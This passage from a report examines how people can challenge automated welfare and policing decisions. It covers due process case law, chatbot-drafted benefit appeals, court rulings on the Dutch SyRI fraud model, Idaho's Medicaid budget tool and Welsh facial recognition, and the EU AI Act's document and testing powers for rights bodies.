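The Treasury estimated that the changes would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. That cost is a serious objection to a court setting budgets, but it has little bearing on whether someone may submit a letter about a loan. The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and the policy meant to replace it is on hold until the judgment.

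### Hearings before a benefit stops

In the United States, the Supreme Court has twice considered whether an agency must hear people before it stops their payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had let welfare recipients object in writing before it cut them off, but offered a proper hearing only afterwards. The Court held 5–3 that this violated due process, because a person eligible for welfare might have nothing to live on while waiting for the hearing.

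The city therefore had to give recipients notice with reasons and a hearing before an impartial official. They could speak, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to pay for one. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, noted that many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper. He accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people for longer and might never get the money back. In dissent, Justice Black predicted that agencies would respond by investigating applicants more thoroughly before granting welfare, leaving some destitute while they waited.

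Six years later the Court limited the rule in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had lost his disability insurance after a state agency reviewed his medical reports. The Court decided that a hearing afterwards was enough, and set out three things for judges to weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
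- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard

The majority reasoned that eligibility for disability insurance did not depend on poverty, and that medical reports were a more reliable basis for a decision than a caseworker's impression of someone's honesty. It added that claimants who won would receive full back pay. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture.

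The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about reversal rates, much as people could about PIP. Claimants won 58.6 per cent of appeals after reconsideration, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3 per cent. The Court said that bare statistics are rarely enough to show whether a procedure is fair.

To apply the test to an automated system, suppose software selects 1,000 people whose subsistence payments of $600 a month will stop immediately, and 300 of the stops are wrong. The loss to each person is as serious as in *Goldberg*. As an extra safeguard, a caseworker could phone each person and check their documents before the payment stops. Suppose this costs $50 a case, delays each stop by two weeks and catches 200 of the 300 mistakes. The agency spends $50,000 on staff and pays 700 ineligible people an extra $300 each. The total is $260,000, or $1,300 for each wrongful stop prevented, which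 is about two months' payment.

If only 10 of the 1,000 stops were wrong and the calls caught 7 of them, the same safeguard would cost about $50,000 for each household. So an agency whose software makes many mistakes has a much weaker case for acting before it hears from the people affected. In Michigan, where 85 per cent of the fraud findings made by software alone were wrong, almost any check would have passed the test.

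In *Mathews*, the Court also assumed that a later hearing would correct mistakes, but a hearing can do that only for people who ask for one. If 10 per cent of the 300 appeal, the other 270 will never receive the back pay on which the Court relied. The Court judged procedures by how they work in typical cases. That standard should count against a system that repeats the same fault in thousands of cases.

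### Asking less of the claimant

After *Goldberg*, several American programmes began to keep paying people who ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect, which often means asking within about ten days of the notice. The short deadline excludes anyone who opens the letter late. People who lose the hearing may have to repay the money, which deters those most afraid of debt. An agency could waive repayment unless the person had been dishonest.

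The cost of continuing payments during an appeal depends mostly on how long appeals take. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against losing £400 a month, wait 37 weeks, and 60 per cent of them win. The agency would owe the winners their money anyway, so the added cost is what it pays the 400 losers, about £3,400 each or £1.4 million in total. Halving the wait would halve this cost. Some people would surely appeal just to keep being paid. Continued payment also doesn't help new applicants, who aren't receiving payments yet.

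Putting the burden of proof on the agency helps even people who never respond. Michigan's software could find claimants guilty because they had not answered a questionnaire. If the agency instead has to prove its case, someone who is in hospital or never sees the letter keeps the benefit until an official finds real evidence. Twala similarly called it absurd to make applicants in South Africa keep the government's databases up to date.

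Claimants know things the agency cannot easily find out, such as cash earnings or who lives in the house. An agency that had to prove everything would let more fraud through or investigate people more intrusively. It seems fair to ask claimants for facts about their own lives, and to make the agency show that its data are current and that it has interpreted them correctly. For example, the agency would have to ask what a deposit was for before treating it as income.

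Offices and telephones take staff time, though perhaps less than van Eeden feared. If 5 per cent of the 15 million people on the South African system each needed 20 minutes at an office to apply, that would take 250,000 hours, or about 170 staff for a year. The monthly checks could stay automatic. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada lets appellants in benefit cases have a hearing in person if they want one and guides those without a representative, according to its *Annual report for the 2025 to 2026 fiscal year*. It heard just over 6,000 appeals that year, so its methods may not suit a system with a million a month. An agency should add routes rather than replace one with another. The PIP claimants who dreaded the telephone wanted an online form, but others still preferred to call.

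Advisers can increase the number of people who appeal and the number who win. Suppose an adviser costs £50,000 a year, handles 300 cases at five hours each, and wins 70 per cent of them. Each corrected decision then costs about £240. A claimant who wins PIP's standard daily living rate receives almost £4,000 a year, far more than the advice costs. The treasury, however, would pay for the advice, the department's response and the award. More appeals would also lengthen the queue at a tribunal that already had 129,000 open benefit cases in June 2026, unless the department corrected its mistakes before the hearing.

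Group claims require the least effort from most people, because a few can sue on behalf of everyone. The South African case relies on 79 statements and could change the rules for millions. But by November 2026 it had been running for more than three years, and people who had been refused under the disputed rules had received no money from it. A group claim also works best when one rule harms everyone in the same way, so someone whose file contains a unique mistake still needs to appeal.

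Of these measures, the burden of proof seems the most valuable for automated systems, because it protects the large majority who do not appeal. Advisers should come next. Because they see many refusals, they may also recognise a repeated fault and bring the group claim.

### Appeals written with chatbots

Free chatbots now do some of an adviser's work. A claimant can photograph a refusal letter, ask in Zulu or Polish what it means, and get a draft appeal in formal English within a minute. This could remove several of the obstacles the PIP claimants described, particularly for people who are exhausted or write badly. Chatbots will not help anyone without a phone, and people who use them may be sending their medical history to a private company.

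Mistakes have mostly come to light in courts, where opponents look up citations. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a homeless man's claim against Haringey council, in which his barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that the barrister had either used it or deliberately fabricated the cases. That August, Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, dismissed a claim that a former employee had prepared with ChatGPT. He had filed it about two and a half years after losing his job, although the limit was 21 days. The official who decided the case called the claim hopeless and a waste of the commission's resources.

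Neither was an ordinary benefit appeal, and models have improved a good deal since 2025. A claimant who only needs to explain that a deposit was a loan has no reason to cite case law, so invented precedents should do less harm in such an appeal. An invented fact is more dangerous, because the tribunal may stop believing the rest of the appeal if a chatbot adds that the claimant "cannot walk 20 metres" and the medical records show otherwise.

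Easier drafting will probably also bring more appeals, including weak ones. The official statistics do not record how people wrote their appeals, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the recent rise in British benefit appeals is due to chatbots. If chatbots increased appeals by another 10 per cent, the tribunal would receive 4,600 more cases a quarter, when it already closes far fewer than it receives. Some of those cases would come from people who were wrongly refused and would otherwise have given up, so discouraging chatbots to limit the caseload would deter them too.

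## Tribunals and courts without technical expertise

Appeals that reach a hearing usually come before a judge who cannot read code and has no staff who can. Often this does not matter, because the judge needs only the bank statement and the regulations to decide, for example, whether a loan from a brother counts as income. But deciding whether a fraud model is unfair to immigrants requires figures on thousands of other people and somebody who can interpret them.

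How much a lack of technical expertise matters also depends on the judge's powers. A tribunal that carries out merits review can work out the right award without knowing why the software got it wrong. It cannot do this if the law defines the correct award as whatever the software produces, or if the tribunal has no power to replace the software's output. In judicial review, the claimant may have to show what the software did before the court can decide whether that was lawful.

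### What British judges lack

Alshehri set out to identify what makes it hard for British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen to review automated decisions. Interviewing judges was impractical, partly because of the pandemic, so the study uses 53 documents, including government reports, judgments, experts' statements and a few recordings. Alshehri searched them for terms such as "black box", "expertise" and "cost", labelled the relevant passages with 16 codes, and grouped the codes under three obstacles:

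- **Lack of transparency:** reviewers cannot find out how a system works or what data it uses, or find out too late.
- **Regulatory gap:** the law does not make clear who is responsible, offers few remedies, and allows only three months to apply for judicial review.
- **Expertise gap:** reviewers cannot assess technical evidence themselves, so cases take longer and somebody has to pay for experts.

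About 90 per cent of the selected passages mention a lack of transparency. This partly reflects the search terms, which included "transparency" itself.

The evidence for the expertise gap is the weakest. Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, said in a 2023 speech that judges are poorly equipped to tell whether an automated system uses a defective method. Several reports make the same point about courts and regulators. But the 2024 survey of judges that Alshehri cites recorded complaints about computers, technical support and training in the courts, and did not cover how well judges can assess an algorithm. Another document, about a Universal Credit appeal, is mostly about how difficult the income regulations are, which is a legal problem. Alshehri acknowledges that the documents do not quantify the extra cost and delay.

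Judges probably lack technical expertise, since few have studied statistics. But in the best-known cases, they had more trouble getting information than understanding it.

### What each ground of review requires

A claimant can attack an automated decision on several legal grounds, some of which require far more technical evidence than others.

| Ground | What the judge has to find out | Evidence needed |
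|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | Whether the law allows the agency to use software in this way | The statute and regulations |
| No proper notice | Whether the person could tell what to dispute | The letter |
| Irrelevant facts | Whether the agency counted something it should have ignored, or ignored something it should have counted | The inputs and the rules |
| Fettered discretion | Whether officials could make exceptions | Instructions to staff, and their testimony |
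| No equality assessment | Whether the agency considered the effect on different groups | The agency's own records |
| Indirect discrimination | Whether the system disadvantages one group without good reason | Results for everyone, by group, and usually a statistician |

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the profiling of unemployed people because parliament had not authorised the use of their data, so the Tribunal did not need to know how accurate the profiles were. The first ruling against Arkansas's care algorithm was similarly based on the lack of any explanation in letters. Fettered discretion is a little harder to prove. If a statute says that an official "may" make an exception, the agency cannot have a rule of never making one, but a claimant may need to show that staff treated the software's recommendation as final.

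A tribunal can easily tell whether software that follows fixed rules relied on irrelevant facts, because a list of inputs and a copy of the rules will usually settle the matter. This is harder with a statistical model. An agency can truthfully say that nationality is not an input, even though the model uses postcode and language in a way that has nearly the same effect. Only a comparison of results across nationalities would reveal this.

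Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the agency cannot justify the rule. The judge has to compare how the system treats each group. If the results differ, the agency may reply that the model catches a lot of fraud, and the judge must then consider whether another model could catch as much with less harm. Answering that question might require someone to build the other model.

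### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud, according to *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Hague District Court's summary of its ruling. SyRI could link 17 categories of data that public bodies already held. A model gave points for suspicious signs, with more for rarer ones, and flagged totals above a fixed threshold as possible matches for analysts to check. The authorities could keep the resulting risk report for two years without telling the person it was about.

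Several organisations sued the government over SyRI, which they said used deep learning and data mining. The government said SyRI compared existing files using a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check the government's description.

The court did not need to settle the disagreement. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, but the European Convention on Human Rights requires such an intrusion to be necessary and to have adequate safeguards. The law behind SyRI gave no information about how the model worked, how it had been validated, or which facts could raise a person's risk. The court therefore held that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and violated the right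 to private life. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

The court left several other questions open, including whether the law was clear enough to authorise SyRI and whether risk reports counted as automated decisions under the GDPR. It also could not determine whether SyRI discriminated. The government had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased links based on low income or an immigrant background. Without access to the model, the court could not tell whether the government had controlled that risk.

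A court can use this reasoning without technical staff, because it only has to decide whether the government has supplied something that can be checked. The reasoning would be less useful if the government produced a 200-page validation study, because somebody would then have to judge the study's quality.

### Care budgets in Idaho

In Idaho, a lawsuit over unexplained cuts led a judge to examine the software's data as well. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, filed in 2012, concerns adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home or in the community through Medicaid. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state cut their assistance and said the reasons were "trade secrets". The claimants won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the state release its formulas.

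The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how software calculated each person's budget. An assessor recorded the person's needs on a form, and the software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other answers.

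Judge Lynn Winmill found many faults that had nothing to do with the calculation. People who lost the informal review of their budget received no reasons. To win a larger budget they had to show that they needed it for their "health and safety", but nobody had written down what that meant. They could not show the hearing officer the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. The state assumed that someone would help them appeal, although 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative.

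Winmill also examined how the state had built the tool. The state started with 3,512 people's records and used 733, or about a fifth. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and one of the remaining records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. Its staff estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of participants would get too little. Earlier, when staff reconsidered disputed budgets by hand, they had raised 62 per cent of them.

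Winmill concluded that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process. He ordered the state to define "health and safety", give reasons, let people use the booklet in appeals, make sure each person had a suitable representative, and work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve and regularly test the tool.

Any judge could follow these figures, but the claimants' lawyers first had to find them, by questioning the state's analyst under oath and hiring their own expert. By 2016 the court had awarded them $400,234 in interim fees for four years' work. The state wanted to delay paying $173,547 of this, including the cost of investigating the tool. Winmill refused, because understanding the tool had been crucial to the arguments the claimants had won. So even their arguments about notice and appeals depended partly on technical work.

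The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, and Winmill told the parties to try to agree rather than choosing between them. They settled, and the court approved the settlement in January 2017, as the US District Court for the District of Idaho recounted in a later order. The state promised a new tool, but the assessment it chose came with another secret manual. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023), a magistrate judge held that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals "defies logic".

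The state missed deadlines in 2020 and 2022, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). A paper published by the Idaho Legislature (2026) says the state had planned to introduce the new model in June 2022 but postponed it after the claimants' lawyers raised new concerns and the parties returned to court. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps the two sides reach decisions and reports to the judge. News From The States reported in 2026 that a court order was still keeping the new tool out of use. The state has also promised an improvement that needs no new software. Medicaid will pay and train people to help participants appeal, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

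### Facial recognition in Wales

South Wales Police tested live facial recognition at about 50 public events between 2017 and 2019. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and alerted an officer to possible matches. It may have scanned about 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, argued among other things that the police had not considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. A lower court rejected his claim in 2019.

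A police officer had checked the software's alerts from about a year of use for bias. Of the 290 alerts, 208 were false, including 66 per cent of the 188 for men and 82 per cent of the 102 for women. The officer attributed many of the false alerts for women to two people on the watchlist with very generic features, and concluded that he had seen no bias.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) explains why these figures were not enough to answer the question. The police did not know how many men and women had walked past without causing an alert, because the software deleted their images almost immediately to protect their privacy.

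There were 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women, which could be compatible with bias against either sex, depending on how many of each passed the cameras. In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000 men and 50,000 women, the software would have wrongly flagged 1.2 men and 1.7 women in every thousand. If the crowd had contained 50,000 men and 100,000 women, the figures would have been 2.5 men and 0.8 women. To check for bias, the police would have needed a separate test using photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity they knew.

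Two experts also disagreed. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that facial recognition software is often biased when some groups are under-represented in the photographs used to train it. He could not say whether this software was biased, because he had no access to its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for the manufacturer's group, said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially confidential.

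The judges did not decide who was right, because that is not a court's role in judicial review. They considered whether the police had complied with the public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to consider how their policies may affect different groups. They found that the police had not complied, because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

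The court required the police to take reasonable steps to find out about possible bias before and while using the software, and to acquire any information they needed but lacked. The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police, because an authority cannot delegate this duty. Having officers check every match before acting was not enough either. The judges noted that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers.

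The court declared the police's use of facial recognition unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose where to use it and whom to put on the watchlist. But it did not ban the technology, and it held that the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate. It also noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcome the ruling as guidance on who must test a government algorithm and prove that it discriminates. The ruling clearly makes the authority responsible for testing. But someone who claims that a system discriminated against them still needs evidence, and there may be none if the authority has tested badly.

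The judges in this case explained the dispute about training data clearly and gave a legal reason for not resolving it. Jain, an expert in the field, could not have resolved it either, because the manufacturer would not release the data. The judgment therefore gives little support to Alshehri's view that the judges struggled to grasp the technical evidence.

### Experts, disclosure and who pays

In an ordinary English civil case, each side can call an expert with the court's permission. The expert's main duty is to help the court, even against the client's interests. A judge can also order the two sides to share one expert, which is cheaper and avoids a dispute between two experts whom the judge cannot evaluate, but nobody may notice if the shared expert is wrong. American federal judges can appoint an expert themselves and decide how the parties divide the bill. Expert evidence is unusual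 in judicial review because the court does not decide whether the agency made the best decision. However, Alshehri notes that judges may allow it to help them understand a technical matter.

An expert can do little without documents. In English judicial review, public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, including facts that weaken their case. The court can also order them to disclose particular documents. But an agency can disclose only what it knows, and South Wales Police did not know what was in the training data. Documents can also arrive late. The Post Office disclosed a large number of error records very late in the litigation over its Horizon accounting software, as Alshehri recounts.

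People usually need some of this information before they can sue. The Legal Action Group describes how the charity Public Law Project tried to investigate software that the Home Office used to pick out possible sham marriages. The charity sent freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022 and waited nearly eight months for an answer to one request for an internal review. It learned that the tool was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, and that it used eight criteria, most of which the Home Office kept secret. In early 2023 the Home Office revealed that the tool now used six criteria. A couple with three months to apply for judicial review could not have waited for these answers, some of which were out of date when they arrived.

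Benefit tribunals see even less expert evidence, mainly because of the cost. Suppose an expert charges £150 an hour and needs 40 hours to examine a system. The £6,000 bill is more than many benefits pay in a year, and in British social security tribunals a claimant cannot recover this cost from the department even after winning. If the same fault affects 2,000 people, the cost is only £3 each, but a claimant without a lawyer has no way of finding the others.

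The tribunal can reduce this disadvantage by questioning the department itself and insisting on documents. In a 2022 Universal Credit case that Alshehri discusses, the department had not given the first tribunal the claimant's original automated claim or the record of what the claimant had agreed to do in return for the benefit. The tribunal accepted the department's account anyway, a mistake it could have avoided by asking for both documents. The Upper Tribunal overturned the decision, and the department's representative agreed that it was flawed.

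### Whether the law has to change

In *Addressing Disconnection*, the Australian legal scholar Huggins argues that better evidence will not be enough, because administrative law assumes that people make decisions. She identifies three mismatches. Programmers have to turn flexible legal language into exact instructions, and Australian courts cannot correct a misreading until a dispute about someone's rights reaches them. By then the software may have repeated the error thousands of times. The statutes also keep changing, and Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month between 2013 and 2017.

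Her second mismatch concerns what counts as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel interest on his debt. The tax office later demanded the interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. An agency could use the same argument to avoid keeping a promise contained in a message its software generated.

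The rule against bias developed for decision-makers who had prejudged a case or might appear to have done so. It does not fit a model that has no opinions but makes more mistakes about one group. Even if it did, the claimant might be unable to get the evidence. Huggins concludes that courts should adapt their doctrines and that parliaments should also legislate, because judges decide one case at a time and are badly placed to correct a whole system.

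Other scholars think existing law can cope. Huggins cites Coglianese and Lehr, who argue that American agencies' use of machine learning can fit comfortably within conventional legal limits, and Oswald, who thinks English rules on reasons, relevant facts and discretion can apply to algorithms. Huggins herself accepts that a well-designed system need not conflict with administrative law.

The cases partly support the optimists. Judges in The Hague, Idaho and Wales ruled against governments without inventing a new doctrine, as did the South African judge who struck down the checks on the social relief grant in 2025. But these claimants relied on constitutional rights, a human rights convention or a statutory equality duty. Australia has no national bill of rights, so Huggins's argument is stronger there.

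Some of the gaps would be easy to close. A parliament can reverse the effect of *Pintarich* by legislating that the output of an agency's software counts as the agency's decision. Discrimination by statistical models needs a bigger change. The most useful would probably be to require agencies to test their systems on different groups and give the results to anyone who sues. Courts could then use this evidence to apply the existing law of indirect discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice took a step in this direction with its 2025 ruling on trade secrets in automated credit checks.

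### Training and specialist panels

Alshehri recommends teaching law students and judges about AI through real cases, along with some basic coding. A survey cited in the study found that judges wanted to understand AI's legal implications but had little interest in its technical side. Their preference seems sensible, because a judge who has taken a short programming course still could not audit a fraud model and might be too confident in trying to.

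Judges would gain more from learning to ask an agency who tested the system, on how many cases, how often it was wrong, whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups, and whether anyone could reproduce the disputed result. Most of Winmill's criticisms in Idaho came from answers to questions like these. A judge can also draw conclusions from an agency's failure to answer them.

Specialist panels would help evaluate the answers that judges cannot. Tribunals already use them in disability appeals, where a judge often sits with a doctor and someone who has experience of disability. A statistician could also join a panel, but very few benefit appeals would need one.

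Britain's tribunal rules let a judge choose a lead case when several appeals raise the same issue and pause the others until the tribunal has decided it. This is a cheaper way to use scarce experts, since a handful could serve the whole country. But someone first has to notice that the appeals share an issue, which is difficult when different judges hear them months apart and the letters do not mention the software. A tribunal could make this easier by requiring agencies to state in every appeal which system and version they used.

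Alshehri also describes the legal scholar Rebecca Williams's proposal that experts check systems before agencies use them. A specialist body, working rather like a patent office, would inspect confidential material in private and certify the systems that passed, so that each court would not have to repeat the inspection. But a certificate might also make judges less willing to listen to a claimant whose own result was wrong. Courts should therefore treat it as evidence about the system in general, and still ask what happened in the case before them.

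## Ombudsmen, equality bodies and regulators with new powers and few specialists

Courts and tribunals have to wait for someone to bring a case, but oversight bodies, which are public institutions outside an agency, can often investigate it after only a complaint, and some can start without one. They include ombudsmen, data protection authorities and equality bodies, which help enforce anti-discrimination law. An oversight body can ask an agency about thousands of people at once, so it could find a bias that no single claimant could prove.

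The EU's AI Act gives many of these bodies new rights to documents and technical tests, but few seem to have staff who can understand the documents or design the tests.

### From complaint to request

In an invented example, an equality body receives 14 complaints from people born abroad whose housing benefit stopped after a fraud check. It first has to find out whether software selected them, because their letters do not mention any. Many more people may be affected than have complained. *The contribution of national fundamental rights bodies* (2026), a submission by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that public awareness of equality bodies is limited, even among people at risk of discrimination.

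The body needs no technical knowledge to ask the agency its most useful question, which is how many claimants the software flagged, by country of birth. Country of birth is a rough substitute for ethnicity, which the agency does not record. The agency replies that the software flagged 850 of the 10,000 claimants born abroad (8.5 per cent) and 1,200 of the other 30,000 (4 per cent). The difference does not prove discrimination, but a caseworker can now ask the agency to justify it.

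A claimant or charity could also complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Under Article 85, anyone can complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, whether or not they were harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The article does not entitle the complainant to a finding or provide for restoring anyone's benefit.

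People may not know which body to approach. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), many regulators in Britain deal with some of the harms AI causes, but no single body coordinates their work, so some people cannot get redress. Ombudsmen also do not always look beyond the individual complaint. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Ombudsman Review*, announced in March 2026, examines whether British ombudsmen should investigate systemic failures more actively.

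### Asking for documents under Article 77

The figures show what the software did, but the equality body needs the supplier's documents to find out why. Article 77 of the AI Act originally let national bodies that protect fundamental rights request any documentation the Act required for high-risk systems listed in Annex III. They had to inform the market surveillance authority, but the article did not stop them from asking the supplier or the agency directly.

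Since the amendment of July 2026, these bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority instead. The authority must grant access if a body needs the documents for its work. If the authority does not have them, it must get them from the provider or the deployer "where necessary and without undue delay". The body can insist on accessible language and a machine-readable format. The amendment also extended the right of access beyond Annex III systems.

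Using one channel saves work. A small ombudsman's office does not have to find out which company holds the documents or argue with its lawyers, and the authority may already have the documents from an earlier case. Belgium, Germany and Spain have each named about 20 fundamental rights authorities, so without a single channel a supplier there might receive the same request many times. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2026), told members of the European Parliament in his speech *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* that data protection authorities supported the aim of streamlining cooperation.

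The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) opposed the change when it was still a proposal. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) warned that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers who might delay or refuse requests, or filter the information. The commission also expected the extra work to burden those authorities.

The delay could be long, because the Act does not specify a number of days. Suppose a supplier takes 30 days to answer any request, and the authority takes 10 days to forward it and another 10 to check the reply for trade secrets. The body then waits 50 days instead of 30. If the reply omits the error rates and the body has to ask again, it waits 100 days instead of 60.

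The risk to independence depends on who the authority is. The Act requires it to be impartial, but Hungary has given the role to its Minister for Enterprise Development, according to a tracker kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. A body investigating another Hungarian ministry's software would therefore depend on a member of the same government for the AI Act documents.

According to the amendment's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to request information directly, without going through the market surveillance authority. A data protection authority can still use its full powers under the GDPR, and an ombudsman can usually demand an agency's files under national law. Equality bodies with weak national powers lose the most from the amendment. Where the law allows, a body should probably send two requests on the same day, one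 to the agency for outcome figures and letters and one to the market surveillance authority for the supplier's documentation.

### Reading the documents and asking for a test

A supplier's documentation may run to hundreds of pages, and a lawyer may not notice what it leaves out. IHREC lists what to look for: where the data came from, whether they represent the people affected, how the system has performed in use, and how its errors are distributed between protected groups. IHREC argues that the documents are insufficient if any of these is missing or unclear, or if the body asked for accessible language and did not get it.

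Under Article 77(3), the body can request a technical test of a high-risk system only if the documents are insufficient. It must send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which must then organise the test within a reasonable time and with the body's "close involvement".

In the housing example, the testers could take 500 closed claims, change only the postcode on each, run both versions through the software and count how many flags changed. They would need a working copy of the system but no access to its code. The equality body has to tell the testers what it wants to know before they start. Otherwise, they might measure only overall accuracy and report that the model is right 95 per cent of the time, which would not show whether it discriminates.

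The draft guidance that IHREC commented on described close involvement as consultation on the test plan, a contact person during the test, and access to the detailed results. IHREC wanted the body to take part at every stage. It also asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent cases, because the draft let the authority's capacity influence what counts as a reasonable time.

Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which many agencies do not hold. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An investigator who arrives two years later may find only the supplier's summary. Agencies should therefore keep the results for each group even after deleting the personal data.

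Secrecy is a greater obstacle in immigration cases. When an immigration or asylum authority builds its own high-risk system, the Act (as reproduced by Osborne Clarke) requires the technical documentation to stay on the authority's premises, where only market surveillance staff with security clearance may see it. An equality body investigating a visa-scoring tool may therefore have to rely on those staff to describe the documentation.

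### What each body can order

If the equality body concludes that the fraud model discriminates, national law determines what happens next. Some equality bodies can take a case to court, although FRA notes that a lack of resources limits how often they do. Ombudsmen mostly make recommendations, and FRA found that the responsible authorities may ignore them. EU directives on standards for equality bodies entitle those bodies to ask what a public authority has done about a recommendation, but EU law gives ombudsmen no similar right.

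Data protection authorities can order an agency to change how it processes personal data, or to stop. Market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers over the system itself. If an authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system. After consulting the relevant rights body, the authority can also demand changes under Article 82 to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers fundamental rights.

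None of these powers restores a payment, so the 14 people who complained would still need the agency to reconsider their claims or a tribunal to overturn the decisions.

An oversight body can also reach a useful finding without examining a model. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026), the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to keep better records of when the outside experts who evaluate applications for EU funds use AI. An investigator needs no programming skills to see that a record is missing, and without that record nobody could later work out whether AI had influenced a rejection.

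### Powers that began before the documents existed

The amendment did not postpone Article 77, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the duties to write technical documentation, keep logs and assess effects on fundamental rights do not begin until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. A body that requests these records before then may find that they do not exist.

For older systems, the wait could last until August 2030. The preamble extends this grace period to new copies of the same type and model, unless the design changes. An agency could therefore start using a fraud model in 2029 that the supplier first sold in early 2027, and not have to produce the AI Act's documents for another year.

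The right to a test may also be unusable for now, because it covers high-risk systems and the rules that define them have been postponed. A market surveillance authority could argue that it does not have to organise a test before December 2027.

Until then, investigators have to rely on documents written for other purposes, which may include the contract, the supplier's manual, staff instructions, any pre-launch test results, and the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. The AI Act's bans have also applied since February 2025. PPC Land's *Council of Europe unveils AI discrimination playbook for regulators* describes guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, on how equality bodies can use these bans, including the one on social scoring, in areas such as welfare.

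The amendment made rights bodies dependent on market surveillance authorities, but some had none to ask. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 EU countries had named their fundamental rights authorities, but only nine had designated both of the national enforcement authorities that the Act requires. Six had designated neither, including Belgium, which had named 20 rights authorities. The deadline for designating both was 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may start legal proceedings against countries that missed it.

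### Money and staff

Governments named rights authorities much faster than they funded them. By 2 May 2025, 25 of the 27 countries had appointed 210 of them, according to Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group. Naming an existing ombudsman costs a government almost nothing, so the total is a poor indication of how many of these bodies can carry out a technical investigation.

The clearest evidence comes from Ireland, where the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the nine designated bodies whether they had received more money for their new role. The data protection and electoral commissions did not respond, and the other seven said they had received none, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. The Law Society Gazette's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025) reported that July that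 some of the seven had learned the government did not intend to give them any.

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the council, said that as far as the council knew, only the Data Protection Commission had the necessary technical knowledge. His statement was not based on a count of specialists. The survey was done a year before the powers began, so some budgets may have changed since. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey or published comparable staffing figures for other countries.

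FRA's submission of June 2026 suggests that the problem is widespread. Drawing on evidence from 2020 to 2026, it describes inadequate resources as a persistent challenge for many national rights bodies, often because governments gave them new tasks without more money. It also reports that Belgium's federal government agreed in 2025 to cut the budget of Unia, an equality body, by 25 per cent. The submission covers all of these bodies' work and mentions AI only briefly, so it doesn't show how many lack technical staff. The EU's directives on equality bodies require adequate human, technical and financial resources, and IHREC argues that these resources should grow with the new role.

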